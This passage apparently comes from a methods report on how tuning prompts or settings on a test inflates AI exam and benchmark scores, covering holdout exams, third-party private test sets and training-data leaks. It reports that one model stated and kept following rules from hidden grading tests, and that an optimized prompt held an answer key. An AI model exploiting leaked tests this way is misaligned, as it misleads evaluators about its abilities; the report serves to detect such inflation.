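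The experiment also differs from prompt tuning. The search drew each set of settings at random, regardless of earlier scores, so there was no adaptive reuse. Nobody read the models' mistakes, so nobody could use them to adjust the method. The largest language model had 142 million parameters, less than a thousandth of the 175 billion in GPT-3. Fregonara and colleagues say that manual tuning, or an automatic search that learns from earlier results, could produce larger gaps.

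### Rewriting prompts

Fox, Markham and colleagues measured what happens when a program rewrites prompts and chooses among them on a small test (*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, 2026). They studied AI scribes, which draft a doctor's notes from a consultation. Companies often check these notes with an AI judge, a second model that reads the transcript and the note to look for problems. To test the judges, the researchers made pairs of notes that were identical except that one lacked a fact from the consultation. A judge's score is the share of pairs in which it rates the incomplete note lower, with ties counting half, so guessing gives 50%.

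The researchers tried to improve the judges with GEPA, an optimizer in which a second model reads the judge's mistakes and rewrites the prompt. The rewriting model saw mistakes from 45 consultations, and the researchers used another 20, with 48 pairs of notes, to choose the best prompt. They set aside the remaining 47, with 131 pairs, before the search began and used them only for the final comparison.

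Two prompts each went through 15 rounds of rewriting. For the prompt that checks whether a note contains particular facts, the winning rewrite gained 5.2 points on the 20 consultations and lost 2.3 points on the 47 held-out ones. For the prompt that judges the whole note at once, the winning rewrite gained 7.3 points on the 20 and 0.4 on the 47. The original prompts also ran on both groups, so a difference in difficulty between the groups can't explain why the gains disappeared.

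The evidence of inflation is stronger for the fact-checking prompt. Its 95% confidence interval on the held-out consultations runs from a loss of 7.4 points to a gain of 2.7, which excludes the earlier gain of 5.2 points. For the whole-note prompt, the interval runs from a loss of 12.6 points to a gain of 13.3, so a real gain of 7.3 points remains possible. The search also used one answer per note from that judge, while the final test combined eight.

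A significance test on the 20 consultations would already have cast doubt on the improvements. The winning fact-checking prompt did better than the original on 8 pairs and worse on 3, which happens fairly often by chance (p = 0.23). The whole-note prompt did better on 13 and worse on 10. Three runs of the original whole-note prompt on the same 131 held-out pairs scored from 53.1% to 64.9%, a wider spread than either supposed improvement.

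The winning fact-checking prompt had grown from 564 characters to 3,183. The additions were reasonable clinical advice, such as not treating a suspected diagnosis as a confirmed one, so someone reading the prompt would probably have expected it to help.

In an earlier search, Fox and colleagues had used the same 22 consultations both to show the rewriting model its mistakes and to choose the winning prompt. That prompt raised a false alarm on 2 of the 22 complete notes (9.1%), but its false-alarm rate on new consultations was 21.9%. Its instruction to list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note was useful, but the judge could not reason before answering. When the researchers later allowed it to reason, the same prompt's score on the held-out pairs rose from 54.6% to 66.9%, with an interval of 5.9 to 18.9 points for the gain. The held-out set was therefore large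 enough to detect an improvement of that size.

Microsoft researchers had found no such loss three years earlier, in a study much more similar to OpenAI's exam evaluation. *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (Nori, Lee and colleagues, 2023) introduced Medprompt, a method for answering multiple-choice medical questions with GPT-4. For each question, a program finds five similar questions in a separate training set and shows them to GPT-4 with explanations that GPT-4 wrote. GPT-4 then answers five times, with the options in a different order each time, and the most common answer becomes the final one.

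The researchers who developed Medprompt, a prompting method, treated the choice of prompt as a possible source of overfitting. Before they started, they randomly set aside 20% of each of nine medical datasets as an "eyes-off" part and developed the method on the rest. Medprompt averaged 90.6% on the questions used in development and 91.3% on the eyes-off questions, and it did better on the eyes-off part in six of the nine datasets.

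A random split tends to produce two comparable sets of questions, so the result is good evidence against large inflation, but it can't rule out inflation of a point or two. PubMedQA, one of the nine datasets, has 500 questions, so its unseen part had only 100, and a score of 82% on 100 questions has a standard error of nearly 4 points. The 0.7-point advantage on unseen questions is most likely due to chance. Some of the researchers had already tested GPT-4 on these datasets with simple prompts, so the set-aside questions weren't entirely new to the team, though they were new to the Medprompt project.

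Medprompt had several advantages over the prompts in the clinical study. Its developers could use about 1,000 questions from MedQA and more than 3,000 from MedMCQA, instead of 48 pairs of notes. They used one method for all nine datasets, so a trick that helped with only one would have raised the average very little. The method contained no advice about particular medical topics, and its solved examples came from separate training questions. On eight other datasets in fields such as law, accounting and nursing, it beat a plain prompt by an average of 7.3 points, about the same as the 7.1 points on the medical datasets.

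### Test sets that researchers reused for years

Before language models became common, the main worry was about popular image benchmarks, because thousands of researchers had chosen their models by scores on the same few test sets for about a decade. In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) built a new CIFAR-10 test set, following the original procedure as closely as they could, and found that accuracy fell by 4 to 10 points for a broad range of models. A larger study by the same group, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019), used 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet.

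The researchers argue that most of each drop has a cause other than inflation. They divide the drop into three parts: the effect of adapting models to the old test set, a difference in difficulty between the old and new images, and chance. Chance is too small to explain it, since a 95% interval for 10,000 images extends about one point in each direction.

"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" compared older models with newer ones to separate adaptation from difficulty. Newer models lost less accuracy on the new tests. If adaptation had inflated the scores, they should have lost more, because they came out of more years of tuning on the same images. The best CIFAR-10 model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while a much older type of model fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. Each point gained on the old test corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 for ImageNet. The order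 of the models hardly changed.

The difficulty of the new test set depended on small decisions about how to build it. Recht and colleagues, like the original ImageNet team, asked crowd workers to pick out the pictures that showed a given object. They made three versions of the test set, which differed in how many workers had to agree on a picture. Compared with the original test, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the version that best matched the original level of agreement, and 2.1 points higher on the version with the pictures workers agreed on most. All the images had correct labels. The score on a second exam can therefore differ by ten points or more even if nobody tuned on the first.

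Comparing old and new models can't detect inflation that is the same for every model, as Recht and colleagues acknowledge. This is a serious gap, because Fregonara and colleagues later found in an experiment that tuning on the test set raised all the models' scores by similar amounts, which a comparison of rankings or trends would have missed.

Kaggle contests avoid the problem of unequal difficulty by splitting the test data at random. Teams see public scores from one part, and private scores from the rest decide the winner. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, also from 2019, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared the two scores in 120 contests with at least 1,000 entries each. They found little sign of overfitting in most contests.

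They looked most closely at the contests scored by accuracy. Even among the top tenth of entries, where overfitting should be greatest, public scores were usually within a point of private ones. In one contest with 24,532 entries, the top entries' public scores were about one point too high. In another large contest, they were too low by a similar amount. Adaptation did have a detectable effect. In the four largest contests, differences too big to be chance were most common among the top entries and least common among the teams' first entries. With tens of thousands of test examples, though, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant.

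Roelofs and colleagues conclude that their findings "call into question" whether limiting the reuse of test sets makes results more reliable. This may be right for tests of the size they studied, but it doesn't carry over to exams. Roelofs and colleagues treated several contests with large gaps between public and private scores as outliers, and attributed some of the gaps to non-random splits and others to very small tests. The public parts of those small tests had 90, 209 and 400 examples, which is the size of a typical exam. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) also reports, from more recent data, that public and private scores generally move together over the course of a contest, although the gap is large in some contests.

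### Labelled examples that nobody counted

A related fault can make a model seem to need fewer solved examples than it does. Developers often call a result "few-shot" even when they used hundreds of other solved examples to choose the prompt. In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) studied how well models do when the developer has only the few examples.

The study tested nine models, from 82 million to 175 billion parameters, on questions about 41 kinds of fact, such as where Dante was born, with an average of 12 candidate prompts for each kind. A developer with five solved examples can compare prompts without additional examples by hiding one at a time and checking how well the model predicts it from the other four. Prompts chosen this way scored 5 to 7 points lower than prompts chosen by their accuracy on many additional examples. They were better than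 the average prompt but closed only 20% to 40% of the gap between it and the best one.

Honest prompt selection was also unreliable. At every model size, it had about a 27% chance of choosing a prompt roughly 13 points worse than an average one. Using up to 40 examples instead of five did not consistently help.

The error with these 5 to 7 points is calling the result "few-shot", because the developer needed far more labelled data than that term suggests. Unlike an ordinarily inflated score, the score of a prompt chosen with many examples may hold up on new questions, because the prompt may really be better. Some ordinary inflation may also be present, since Perez and colleagues appear to have used the same 120 or so examples per kind of fact both to choose the best prompts and to score them.

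The same issue arises for OpenAI's exam results. The AP Art History prompt contained five solved problems, but OpenAI used a whole nonholdout exam to help choose the method. The holdout score is a fair estimate of what GPT-4 can do with that method, but not of what someone with only five solved problems could have achieved.

### Why the results differ

The table compares the studies that measured inflation or looked for it directly. Each clinical figure is the gain on the 20 consultations used for choosing minus the gain on the held-out consultations.

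| What people tuned | Questions used for choosing | Attempts | Inflation, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training settings, CIFAR-10 | 11,040 | 30 | 0.1 to 0.2 |
| Training settings, RTE | 509 | 30 | 1.3 to 2.8 |
| Fact-checking prompt for clinical notes | 48 pairs | 15 rounds | 7.5, very uncertain |
| Whole-note prompt for clinical notes | 48 pairs | 15 rounds | 6.9, very uncertain |
| Medprompt | about 400 to 3,350 in the three largest sets described | not reported | none detected |
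| Kaggle entries | often thousands or more | 1,000 or more per contest | usually under 1 |

Inflation has depended more on the number of questions than on the number of attempts. Kaggle teams made thousands of attempts but gained little false accuracy, because most of the tests were large. Fifteen rounds of rewriting produced apparent gains of five to seven points on a test of only 48 pairs of notes. A score near 80% on 48 independent pairs has a standard error of almost 6 points, and these pairs were not fully independent, since several came from the same consultation.

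None of these studies measured inflation from prompt tuning on an ordinary exam of 60 to 100 questions, but the RTE result allows a rough estimate. If inflation is proportional to the standard error, a gap of 1.8 points on 509 questions becomes about 4.5 points on 80 questions, again for the best of thirty attempts. Different prompts for one strong model probably share more errors than thirty separately trained models do, which would make the figure smaller, although hints taken from the exam's own questions would make it larger.

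### Rankings and pass marks

Fregonara and colleagues argue that tuning on the test set may do little harm when the purpose is to rank models and all of them are tuned that way. When they tuned all eight models on the test set, the average ranking stayed the same on three benchmarks. On MRPC and CoLA, one neighboring pair swapped places, but in both cases the gap between the two models was much smaller than the run-to-run variation. The same model came first on every benchmark under both kinds of tuning.

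Those rankings are averages over 30 runs, while a real leaderboard usually shows only one run. Within a single run, tuning everything on the test set changed the order of 1.0 to 3.6 of the 28 pairs of models, depending on the benchmark. But two runs both tuned on validation data ordered 2.5 to 7.2 pairs differently, so chance affected a single ranking more than tuning on the test set did.

The argument fails when some competitors tune on the test and others don't. Fregonara and colleagues also compared each model's test-tuned score with its rivals' validation-tuned scores, and 18 of the 40 models overtook at least one rival. On RTE, a version of the language model BERT went from fifth place to third.

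Perez and colleagues found a published comparison in which the methods had been tuned unequally. ADAPET, a method for training a model on 32 examples, averaged 77.3 points on eight language tasks, ahead of two earlier methods, iPET (76.8) and PET (74.1). ADAPET's developers had chosen its settings using additional labelled examples. When Perez and colleagues chose two of those settings using only the 32 examples, the average fell to about 73, below both earlier methods.

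Different companies rarely put the same effort into tuning, and they seldom publish enough detail for anyone to check. Even a relative claim, such as that one model beats another on a medical exam, therefore needs either a holdout exam or evidence that the evaluators tuned both models equally.

Tuning other models in the same way doesn't correct an absolute claim, because the pass mark stays the same. If the pass mark is 60% and a model's true accuracy is 58%, three points of inflation turn an expected fail into an expected pass.

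Percentiles have the same problem, although they look like rankings. The human candidates could not see their score, revise their approach and answer the same questions again. Comparing them with a model whose method evaluators tuned on the exam is like comparing a model tuned on the test set with rivals tuned on a validation set. A few points can matter a great deal in such comparisons, as the results from GPT-4's two bar exam prompts showed.

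Inflation matters less when a model's true score is far from the passing threshold. A model with a true score of 98% can gain at most two percentage points, and it would pass without them.

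## Assembling the two exams and keeping one unseen

To avoid this inflation, an evaluator needs two exams that are about equally hard but share no questions, reading passages or close variants of questions. The pair can come from two official sittings of an exam or from two commercial practice exams, and OpenAI used both kinds for GPT-4. An evaluator can also pool all the available questions and split them at random into two exams.

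### Where the pair comes from

Two official sittings of an exam are usually the best choice for testing a claim about that exam. The exam board writes mostly new questions each time, so a trick that exploits the oddities of one paper should fail on the other. One paper may be harder, but many boards adjust for this when they convert the number of right answers to a scaled score, so evaluators should compare scaled scores rather than percentages. The adjustment is based on how human candidates perform, though, and a question that is hard for people may be easy for a model. If one paper is newer, it makes the better holdout exam because its questions are less likely to be in the model's training data.

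Commercial practice exams are easier to get, but the publisher may not have tried them on enough candidates to know whether two are equally hard. Exams from the same book may also reuse question templates, for example by changing only the numbers in a sum. Exams from different publishers are more independent, but a lower score on the second exam may only mean that its publisher writes harder questions.

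Dividing the questions randomly makes the two exams equally hard on average, but any particular split may leave one harder than the other. If a model gets 150 of 200 questions right, the difference between its scores on two random halves has a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points. Dividing each topic's questions separately reduces this variation if some topics are harder than others.

The halves are also less independent than two sittings, because any habit of the question writers affects both. If the longest option for each question in a study book is correct unusually often, a prompt that tells the model to prefer detailed options will raise the score on both halves. The holdout score will then be a fair estimate for that book but too high for the real exam.

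Even specialists find it hard to make two tests equally difficult. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, runs ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle benchmarks with public and private tasks. When staff verify an outside entry, the foundation's testing policy, *ARC Prize Verified*, allows a different gap between public and private scores for each version. The limit is 10 points for ARC-AGI-1, where the public tasks are easier, and 3 points for ARC-AGI-2, where the two sets match more closely. For ARC-AGI-3 it is 15 points, because the public tasks are harder. Most measured inflation has been below 8 points, so it would usually stay within a limit of 10 or 15 and go undetected.

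### Keeping related questions together

Many exams include several questions about the same passage, medical case or table. If an evaluator splits such an exam question by question, work on the nonholdout exam can reveal answers to questions on the holdout exam.

Suppose a reading-comprehension passage describes a town's plan to turn its harbor into a marina, and three of the passage's six questions go in each exam. On the nonholdout exam, the model answers that the author supports the plan, but the author lists its benefits only to dispute them. The evaluator adds this question to the prompt as a solved example, with the passage and an explanation of the author's doubts. For one of the holdout questions, the model must choose the statement the author would probably agree with. The prompt now largely contains the answer, although the evaluator never looked at the holdout exam.

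The leak can also happen without copying. One prompt may happen to make the model read this passage correctly, which raises its score on all six questions. The evaluator picks that prompt partly because of this luck on the three nonholdout questions, and the same luck raises the score on the three holdout questions.

One question in the WinoGrande benchmark can reveal much of another, because the benchmark consists largely of twin fill-in-the-blank sentences that differ in only a word or two. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), a study of test questions in training data, let four models keep writing after answering a question and searched the output for other test questions. All four reproduced 12% to 15% of WinoGrande, including two that reproduced very little of most other tests. The study did not flag these matches as leaks, because the similarity between twin sentences can produce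 them on its own.

The remedy is to put all questions that depend on the same material in the same exam. Fox and colleagues did this in their study of AI judges for clinical notes. Their 500 pairs of notes came from 117 consultations, and 45 facts each appeared in two pairs, so dividing the pairs at random could have put the same fact in both exams. They divided the consultations instead. They also dropped five pairs from the evaluation because an earlier prompt search had used the consultations they came from.

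Questions that share a passage also carry less information than the same number of questions on separate passages. If 100 questions come in twenty groups of five, and errors within a group are correlated at 0.1, the standard error at 75% accuracy rises from 4.3 to 5.1 percentage points.

### How to divide 200 questions

Moving questions from the nonholdout exam to the holdout exam makes the published score more precise but makes it harder for evaluators to choose the best method. The table compares three ways to divide 200 separate questions between the two exams for a model with 75% accuracy. The last column shows how much more accurate the winning prompt truly is, on average, than a typical one when the evaluator tries ten prompts whose true accuracies have a standard deviation of 2.5 points. As in the earlier examples, the errors in the prompts' scores have a correlation of 0.8.

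| Nonholdout questions | Holdout questions | Standard error, nonholdout | Standard error, holdout | True gain from choosing among ten prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 150 | 6.1 | 3.5 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 100 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 3.0 |
| 150 | 50 | 3.5 | 6.1 | 3.3 |

Using only 50 questions for tuning, instead of half, lowers true accuracy by about 0.4 points but narrows the 95% interval around the holdout score from about ±8.5 points to about ±7. That seems worthwhile when the evaluator has a short list of prompts and wants to know whether the model passes.

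The trade-off gets worse when the evaluator improves the method by reading mistakes. At 75% accuracy, 50 questions yield only 12 or 13 mistakes. Rare faults are also easier to miss. If 2% of replies never state an answer, there is a 36% chance that 50 questions will produce no such reply, compared with 13% for 100 questions. The evaluator may then discover the fault only during the holdout run.

If the nonholdout exam is too small, the evaluator ends up with a worse method, and the holdout score may understate what the model can do. The score isn't inflated, because the holdout questions are still new. Splitting the questions equally between the two exams is a reasonable default, and evaluators can save questions by debugging their software on unrelated material first.

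### Fixed lists and file hashes

Once the evaluator has divided the questions, someone has to make sure that nobody uses the holdout exam early or quietly changes its contents. *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction to prompt, model, and schema* (Murin, 2026) describes how to do this with unusual completeness. The study tested whether three differently worded prompts would extract the same information from hospital discharge summaries, such as whether a patient had a kidney injury.

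Murin drew three sets of notes at random within each chapter of the standard classification of diseases, so that each set had a similar mix of illnesses. Murin used 200 notes for early debugging, 150 for refining the prompts, and 150 as the holdout. Murin stored each set's list of hospital admissions with the project's code and recorded a SHA-256 hash of each list. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and changing even one character of the file changes the hash.

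A program found places where one prompt regularly disagreed with the other two, and a larger model rewrote that prompt. Two rounds reduced the targeted disagreements from 547 to 75. Murin then froze all three prompts and used the holdout set once. Murin used another 1,000 notes to choose one of the three for later use.

The median agreement between prompts, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.70 on both the refinement set and the holdout set. Kappa is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The equal medians are weak evidence that tuning does no harm, because the study had no answer key and did not measure accuracy, and three prompts can agree on the same wrong answer. The program also rewrote only one of the three prompts, so some overfitting could be missing from the median.

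The hashes show whether a list has changed since Murin recorded them, but not whether anyone ran the holdout notes earlier. Murin was the sole author, so readers have to trust that the holdout exam was used only once. A team can offer better assurance by giving the holdout exam to a colleague who doesn't work on the prompts and having that colleague run the finished method on it.

Murin divided the notes by admission and doesn't mention grouping admissions by patient, so two notes about the same patient could have ended up in different sets. This would have happened rarely, if at all, with 150 notes in each set drawn from 331,793, but it could be a serious leak in a small hospital's records.

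### Private test sets run by a third party

In principle, outside organizations can keep the questions from developers entirely, but the arrangements for three well-known benchmarks differ a lot.

The ARC Prize Foundation holds ARC-AGI's private tasks in two sets. Its staff run commercial models on the "semi-private" set, which has 120 tasks for ARC-AGI-2, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Only a few trusted parties have access to the other set, which the Foundation uses for its competition. The Foundation says sponsors get no privileged access to either set. It runs each model once and tells developers not to use the test for development.

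Testing a commercial model still means sending the tasks to outside servers. The Foundation requires the companies to agree not to keep the data, and it leaves web search off because searches could expose the tasks. It acknowledges that some leakage is possible anyway, and releases a new version of the benchmark about once a year. When it verifies an open-source entry, its staff check the code, add the private tasks and run the program themselves.

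The Foundation also watches the gap between public and semi-private scores. If the gap narrows over time, the semi-private tasks may have leaked, since the public ones are open to everyone. But the gap also narrows when a model gets nearly everything right on both sets, so it is a poor indicator of leaks for the strongest models.

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many fields, has 2,500 public questions and a private set. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* describes the private questions as equal to the public ones in quality and difficulty, and as a way to measure overfitting to the public set. Scale Labs does not say who may test models on the private set and reports no scores on it. Its leaderboard uses only the public questions, which developers can read and tune their models on.

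In September 2026 the Center for AI Safety, which made the benchmark with Scale AI, released an updated version called HLE-Rolling. It replaced some easy questions with harder ones from the private set. The harder questions can no longer serve as a holdout, and the private set may be easier without them.

The most complicated case is FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI produced with money from OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI owns the 300 core problems it commissioned. Epoch AI may test any company's models on them and publish the results, but needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems. OpenAI has also run its own tests on a different subset of the problems with a different method, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*.

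Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* lists what OpenAI could see in the first version:

| Part of FrontierMath, first version | Private problems | Problem and solution | Problem only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 290 | 237 | 53 | 0 |
| Tier 4, the hardest | 48 | 28 | 0 | 20 |

The 53 problems in the middle column offer weaker protection than the 20 that OpenAI could not see, because a developer with access to a problem can try to solve it or write similar ones for training. The second version, from June 2026, has 338 problems, 12 of them public. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* says that OpenAI still has exclusive access to a subset, but does not give the subset's size.

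The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that most of the mathematicians who signed confidentiality agreements had believed only Epoch AI would use their work. In a statement reproduced in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI describes a verbal agreement that OpenAI will not train on the material. As described, the agreement would not stop OpenAI from using the problems to compare prompts or choose between versions of a model.

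Epoch AI has compared scores on the two groups of problems. On Tier 4, GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 problems that OpenAI had and 10 of the 20 that Epoch held out. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* interprets this as no evidence of overfitting. GPT-5.4 Pro showed a similar pattern on Tier 4, solving 25% of the problems OpenAI had and 55% of the held-out ones. On Tiers 1–3, however, it solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others.

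Epoch AI found neither of the GPT-5.4 Pro differences statistically significant. The 10-point gap on Tiers 1–3 has a standard error of about 7.5 points, so it is compatible with no inflation or with a lot. On Tier 4, the held-out problems may be easier, which could hide an advantage from access. A better check would compare OpenAI's models with other companies' models, which have seen neither group of problems. If all the models do better on the held-out problems, those problems are easier.

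Testing a model on its developer's servers can also expose the held-out problems to that developer. Epoch AI tested GPT-5.2 Pro by hand on the ChatGPT website, so the problems held out from OpenAI passed through OpenAI's system, though the solutions didn't have to. For a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, Epoch AI used another hosting company "for data security", which was possible because the model's weights are public. Nobody outside OpenAI can do that with a closed model like GPT-5.2 Pro.

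Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find, because fewer people can check the questions. The June 2026 update of FrontierMath addressed errors in 42% of the problems. A private holdout exam therefore needs careful checking before anyone uses it.

### How hidden questions get into training

Test questions can get into training data through a public copy, a company's logs of user requests, or a contractor who reuses them. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, published in November 2026, gives some of the clearest evidence that models have learned specific test content.

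Part of the study concerns Terminal-Bench, where an AI agent carries out tasks on a computer and a program checks the result with tests the agent can't see. An earlier audit by Schaeffer and Räuker found that 23% of attempts by Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, included rules from these hidden tests as if they were part of its instructions, compared with none by its predecessor, Kimi K3.

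The researchers repeated the audit with one attempt per task, and an automatic judge looked for hidden rules in the models' output. During normal work, K3.1 Pro stated such rules on 9 of 63 tasks and K3 on 1. When the researchers had the models list their instructions, K3.1 Pro stated hidden rules on 34 of 66 tasks and K3 on 6. In one task, writing a harmony in the style of Bach, K3.1 Pro listed the exact ranges that the hidden test allowed for all four voices.

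That example is less conclusive than it looks, because textbooks give conventional ranges for each voice and a model could guess them. The automatic judge may also have made mistakes. Schaeffer and Räuker also found that K3.1 Pro kept following a hidden rule after someone edited the task to contradict it, which is harder to explain by guessing. None of this shows how the rules got into K3.1 Pro's training.

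The study also tested four base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions, on public benchmarks. The researchers showed each model a few solved questions and one new question, then let it keep writing after its answer. They counted another test question as leaked only if the model wrote out the whole question and its reference answer.

| Benchmark | ERNIE-5.5-Flash | MiMo-V2.5 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview |
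|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 96.3% | 73.8% | 9.1% | 6.7% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 85.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 80.1% | 4.4% | 0.8% | 5.1% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 34.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Baidu's ERNIE wrote out several programming problems in their original order, including a misspelling of "example". When the researchers marked every leaked question wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, moving it from first to last among the four models. The second figure is probably too low, because ERNIE might have solved some of those questions without having seen them.

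An evaluator can adapt this test to check a pair of exams without exposing the holdout exam. The prompt contains only nonholdout questions, and a program on the evaluator's own computer searches the model's output for holdout questions. A match is strong evidence that the holdout exam has leaked, if the two exams share no passages or templates. Finding no match proves little, because a model can benefit from questions it doesn't reproduce word for word.

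## Iterating on the nonholdout exam, then freezing the method

With the holdout exam out of reach, the evaluator is free to read every question on the nonholdout exam, study every mistake and run the exam as often as the budget allows. This work is a form of elicitation, which uses prompts, tools or further training to bring out what a model can do. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which such techniques helped as much as five to twenty times more training compute would have. The Institute, which tests models for the British government, drew up a checklist to make its own experiments comparable. The checklist includes a suitable baseline, a choice of analysis, a pilot study and precautions against data leakage, which here means test questions influencing the method.

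### One cycle

The first step is a pilot study. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, suggests setting aside two to five questions for trying things out by hand. It also suggests using them to check that results roughly match published scores, because a hosting company may serve a degraded copy of a model. Five questions can expose a broken setup but are too few to detect a ten-point drop in a model's score.

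The evaluator next runs the whole exam as a baseline, using a plain prompt with little more than the question, the options and a request for a letter. The evaluator then reads every reply that earned no mark and separates format failures from wrong answers. A format failure is a reply in which the program found no usable answer, for instance because the model ran out of space, named two letters or refused. These failures usually have a simple fix that works on any exam, so it makes sense to deal with them first.

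The evaluator then changes one thing, reruns the exam and records the result. The log below is an invented example for a nonholdout exam of 80 questions. "Gained" is the number of questions that went from wrong to right since the previous run, and "lost" is the number that went from right to wrong.

| Run | Change | Reason | Right | Gained | Lost | No usable answer | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
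| 1 | Plain baseline | | 54 | | | 7 | |
| 2 | Higher output limit | Four replies stopped mid-sentence | 57 | 4 | 1 | 3 | Keep |
| 3 | Last line must hold one letter | Three replies named two letters | 59 | 4 | 2 | 0 | Keep |
| 4 | Restate questions with "EXCEPT" or "NOT" | Six wrong answers on such questions | 63 | 5 | 1 | 0 | Keep |
| 5 | "You are an expert" | A colleague's suggestion | 64 | 6 | 5 | 0 | Drop |

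Changing several things at once saves runs, but a helpful change can hide a harmful one. The log should also include failed attempts. *Prompt-Hacking* (Kosch and Feger, 2025), an opinion paper about researchers who reword prompts until they get the result they want, calls for recording the whole process that led to the final prompt. For exams, readers can see from such a record how many attempts the evaluator made. OpenAI's GPT-4 report does not give this number.

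### A general instruction or a hidden answer

Suppose one of the 80 questions is "All of these planets orbit closer to the Sun than the asteroid belt EXCEPT (A) Mercury, (B) Venus, (C) Mars, (D) Jupiter." The model picks A and correctly explains that Mercury lies inside the belt, but it has answered as if the word "EXCEPT" were missing.

The evaluator could add this sentence to the prompt: "If a question contains EXCEPT or NOT, restate what it asks before you compare the options." That should help with negatively worded questions in any subject, including those on the holdout exam. Adding "Jupiter orbits beyond the asteroid belt" would fix this question just as well, but it wouldn't help on the holdout exam unless Jupiter comes up again. Turning the question into a solved example would show the model how to handle this form of question, but would also give it the answer to this one. An invented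 example about another subject would show the form without giving away the answer.

Using the test questions to revise a prompt can greatly raise its score on them. Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, had GPT-5 rewrite a prompt for deciding whether a courtroom statement counts as hearsay under American law. When they gave GPT-5 only separate training questions, the number of correct answers on a 64-question test rose from 44 to 47. When they also gave it the mistakes on the test questions, the number rose to 61.

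A program can search a prompt for text copied from the exam. Mitra and Mahmud searched 19 prompts from their main experiments for runs of eight words shared with the exam. They found matches in only three prompts, and all the matches were stock phrases. But this search would miss the sentence about Jupiter, because its words don't appear in the question. Someone has to read the prompt and check whether each line would make sense to a person who had never seen the exam.

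Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, found both kinds of change in one prompt. They used an automatic prompt optimizer on an AI agent that looks up answers and writes reports with citations. The winning prompt contained sensible general rules, such as giving each claim its own citation and checking that the cited page supports it, but nearly half of its words were an answer key to the training questions.

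The answer key didn't measurably help. On a scale from 0 to 1, the new prompt improved the agent's score by 0.090 on the training questions and by 0.079 on 500 questions about other topics, a difference well within chance. This is only weak evidence that answer keys are harmless in exams, because the agent already got 92% of the training questions right without the key, and most of the score depended on the quality of the citations. An answer key would help on an exam that scores only the letter chosen.

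### Ignoring small gains, and stopping

Run 5 in the invented log has the highest score, but the evaluator dropped the change it tested. Six questions went from wrong to right and five went from right to wrong, which is about what would happen with a change that has no real effect.

Scores can change between runs of the same prompt. Mitra and Mahmud ran an identical prompt twice at temperature 0 on 30 hard mathematics problems, and the model solved four the first time and three the second. A real difference between prompts can also go undetected on a small set. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two prompts for checking whether sources support a claim each got 16 of 24 development examples right, but on 120 new examples, one got ten more right than the other.

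A quick check uses only the questions whose result changed. If two prompts are equally good, each changed question is like a coin flip, and the difference between gains and losses is typically about the square root of the number of changed questions. One of Mitra and Mahmud's rewritten hearsay prompts gained seven test questions and lost six. With 13 changed questions, a difference of three or four would be unremarkable, so a difference of one is not evidence that the rewrite helped. Five gains with no losses fall just short of the usual 5% standard, and six meet it. That standard is for one comparison, and an evaluator who tries twenty changes to the prompt should expect about one to pass by luck.

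Run 4 also fails this test, with five gains and one loss. The evaluator kept the change because all five gains were on questions containing "EXCEPT" or "NOT", where the instruction was supposed to help. The higher output limit can be defended similarly, since fewer replies lacked a usable answer. When a change is meant to fix a particular fault, counting how often that fault occurs is more informative than the total score. If a change has no such purpose and no clear gain, the shorter prompt is the better choice.

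Evaluators should decide in advance how many runs to allow. They can reasonably stop earlier if the format failures are gone and the remaining wrong answers have no common cause. Stopping as soon as the score reaches a pass mark is a poor rule, because the first run to reach it is likely to be a lucky one. Continuing too long won't bias the holdout score, but it can make the method worse. In five of the seven prompt searches that Mitra and Mahmud describe round by round, the score used to choose the prompt peaked before the third and last round.

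### Automatic prompt optimizers

An automatic optimizer, such as the one Fox and colleagues used on clinical notes, runs the same cycle without a person. It can try far more prompts than a person would, and the model that rewrites the prompt reads the exam questions and their answers.

The nonholdout exam must also be split into two parts. The rewriting model learns from one part, and the program chooses between prompts on the other. If both used the same questions, a prompt could score very well just by containing the answers. Even with this split, the score on the part used for choosing is inflated, so the holdout exam is still necessary.

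Lumer and colleagues used 24 tasks for feedback, 24 for choosing and 500 for the final test, with no topic in common. They repeated the search three times from different random starts:

| Search | Gain on the 24 tasks used for choosing | Gain on the 500 held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
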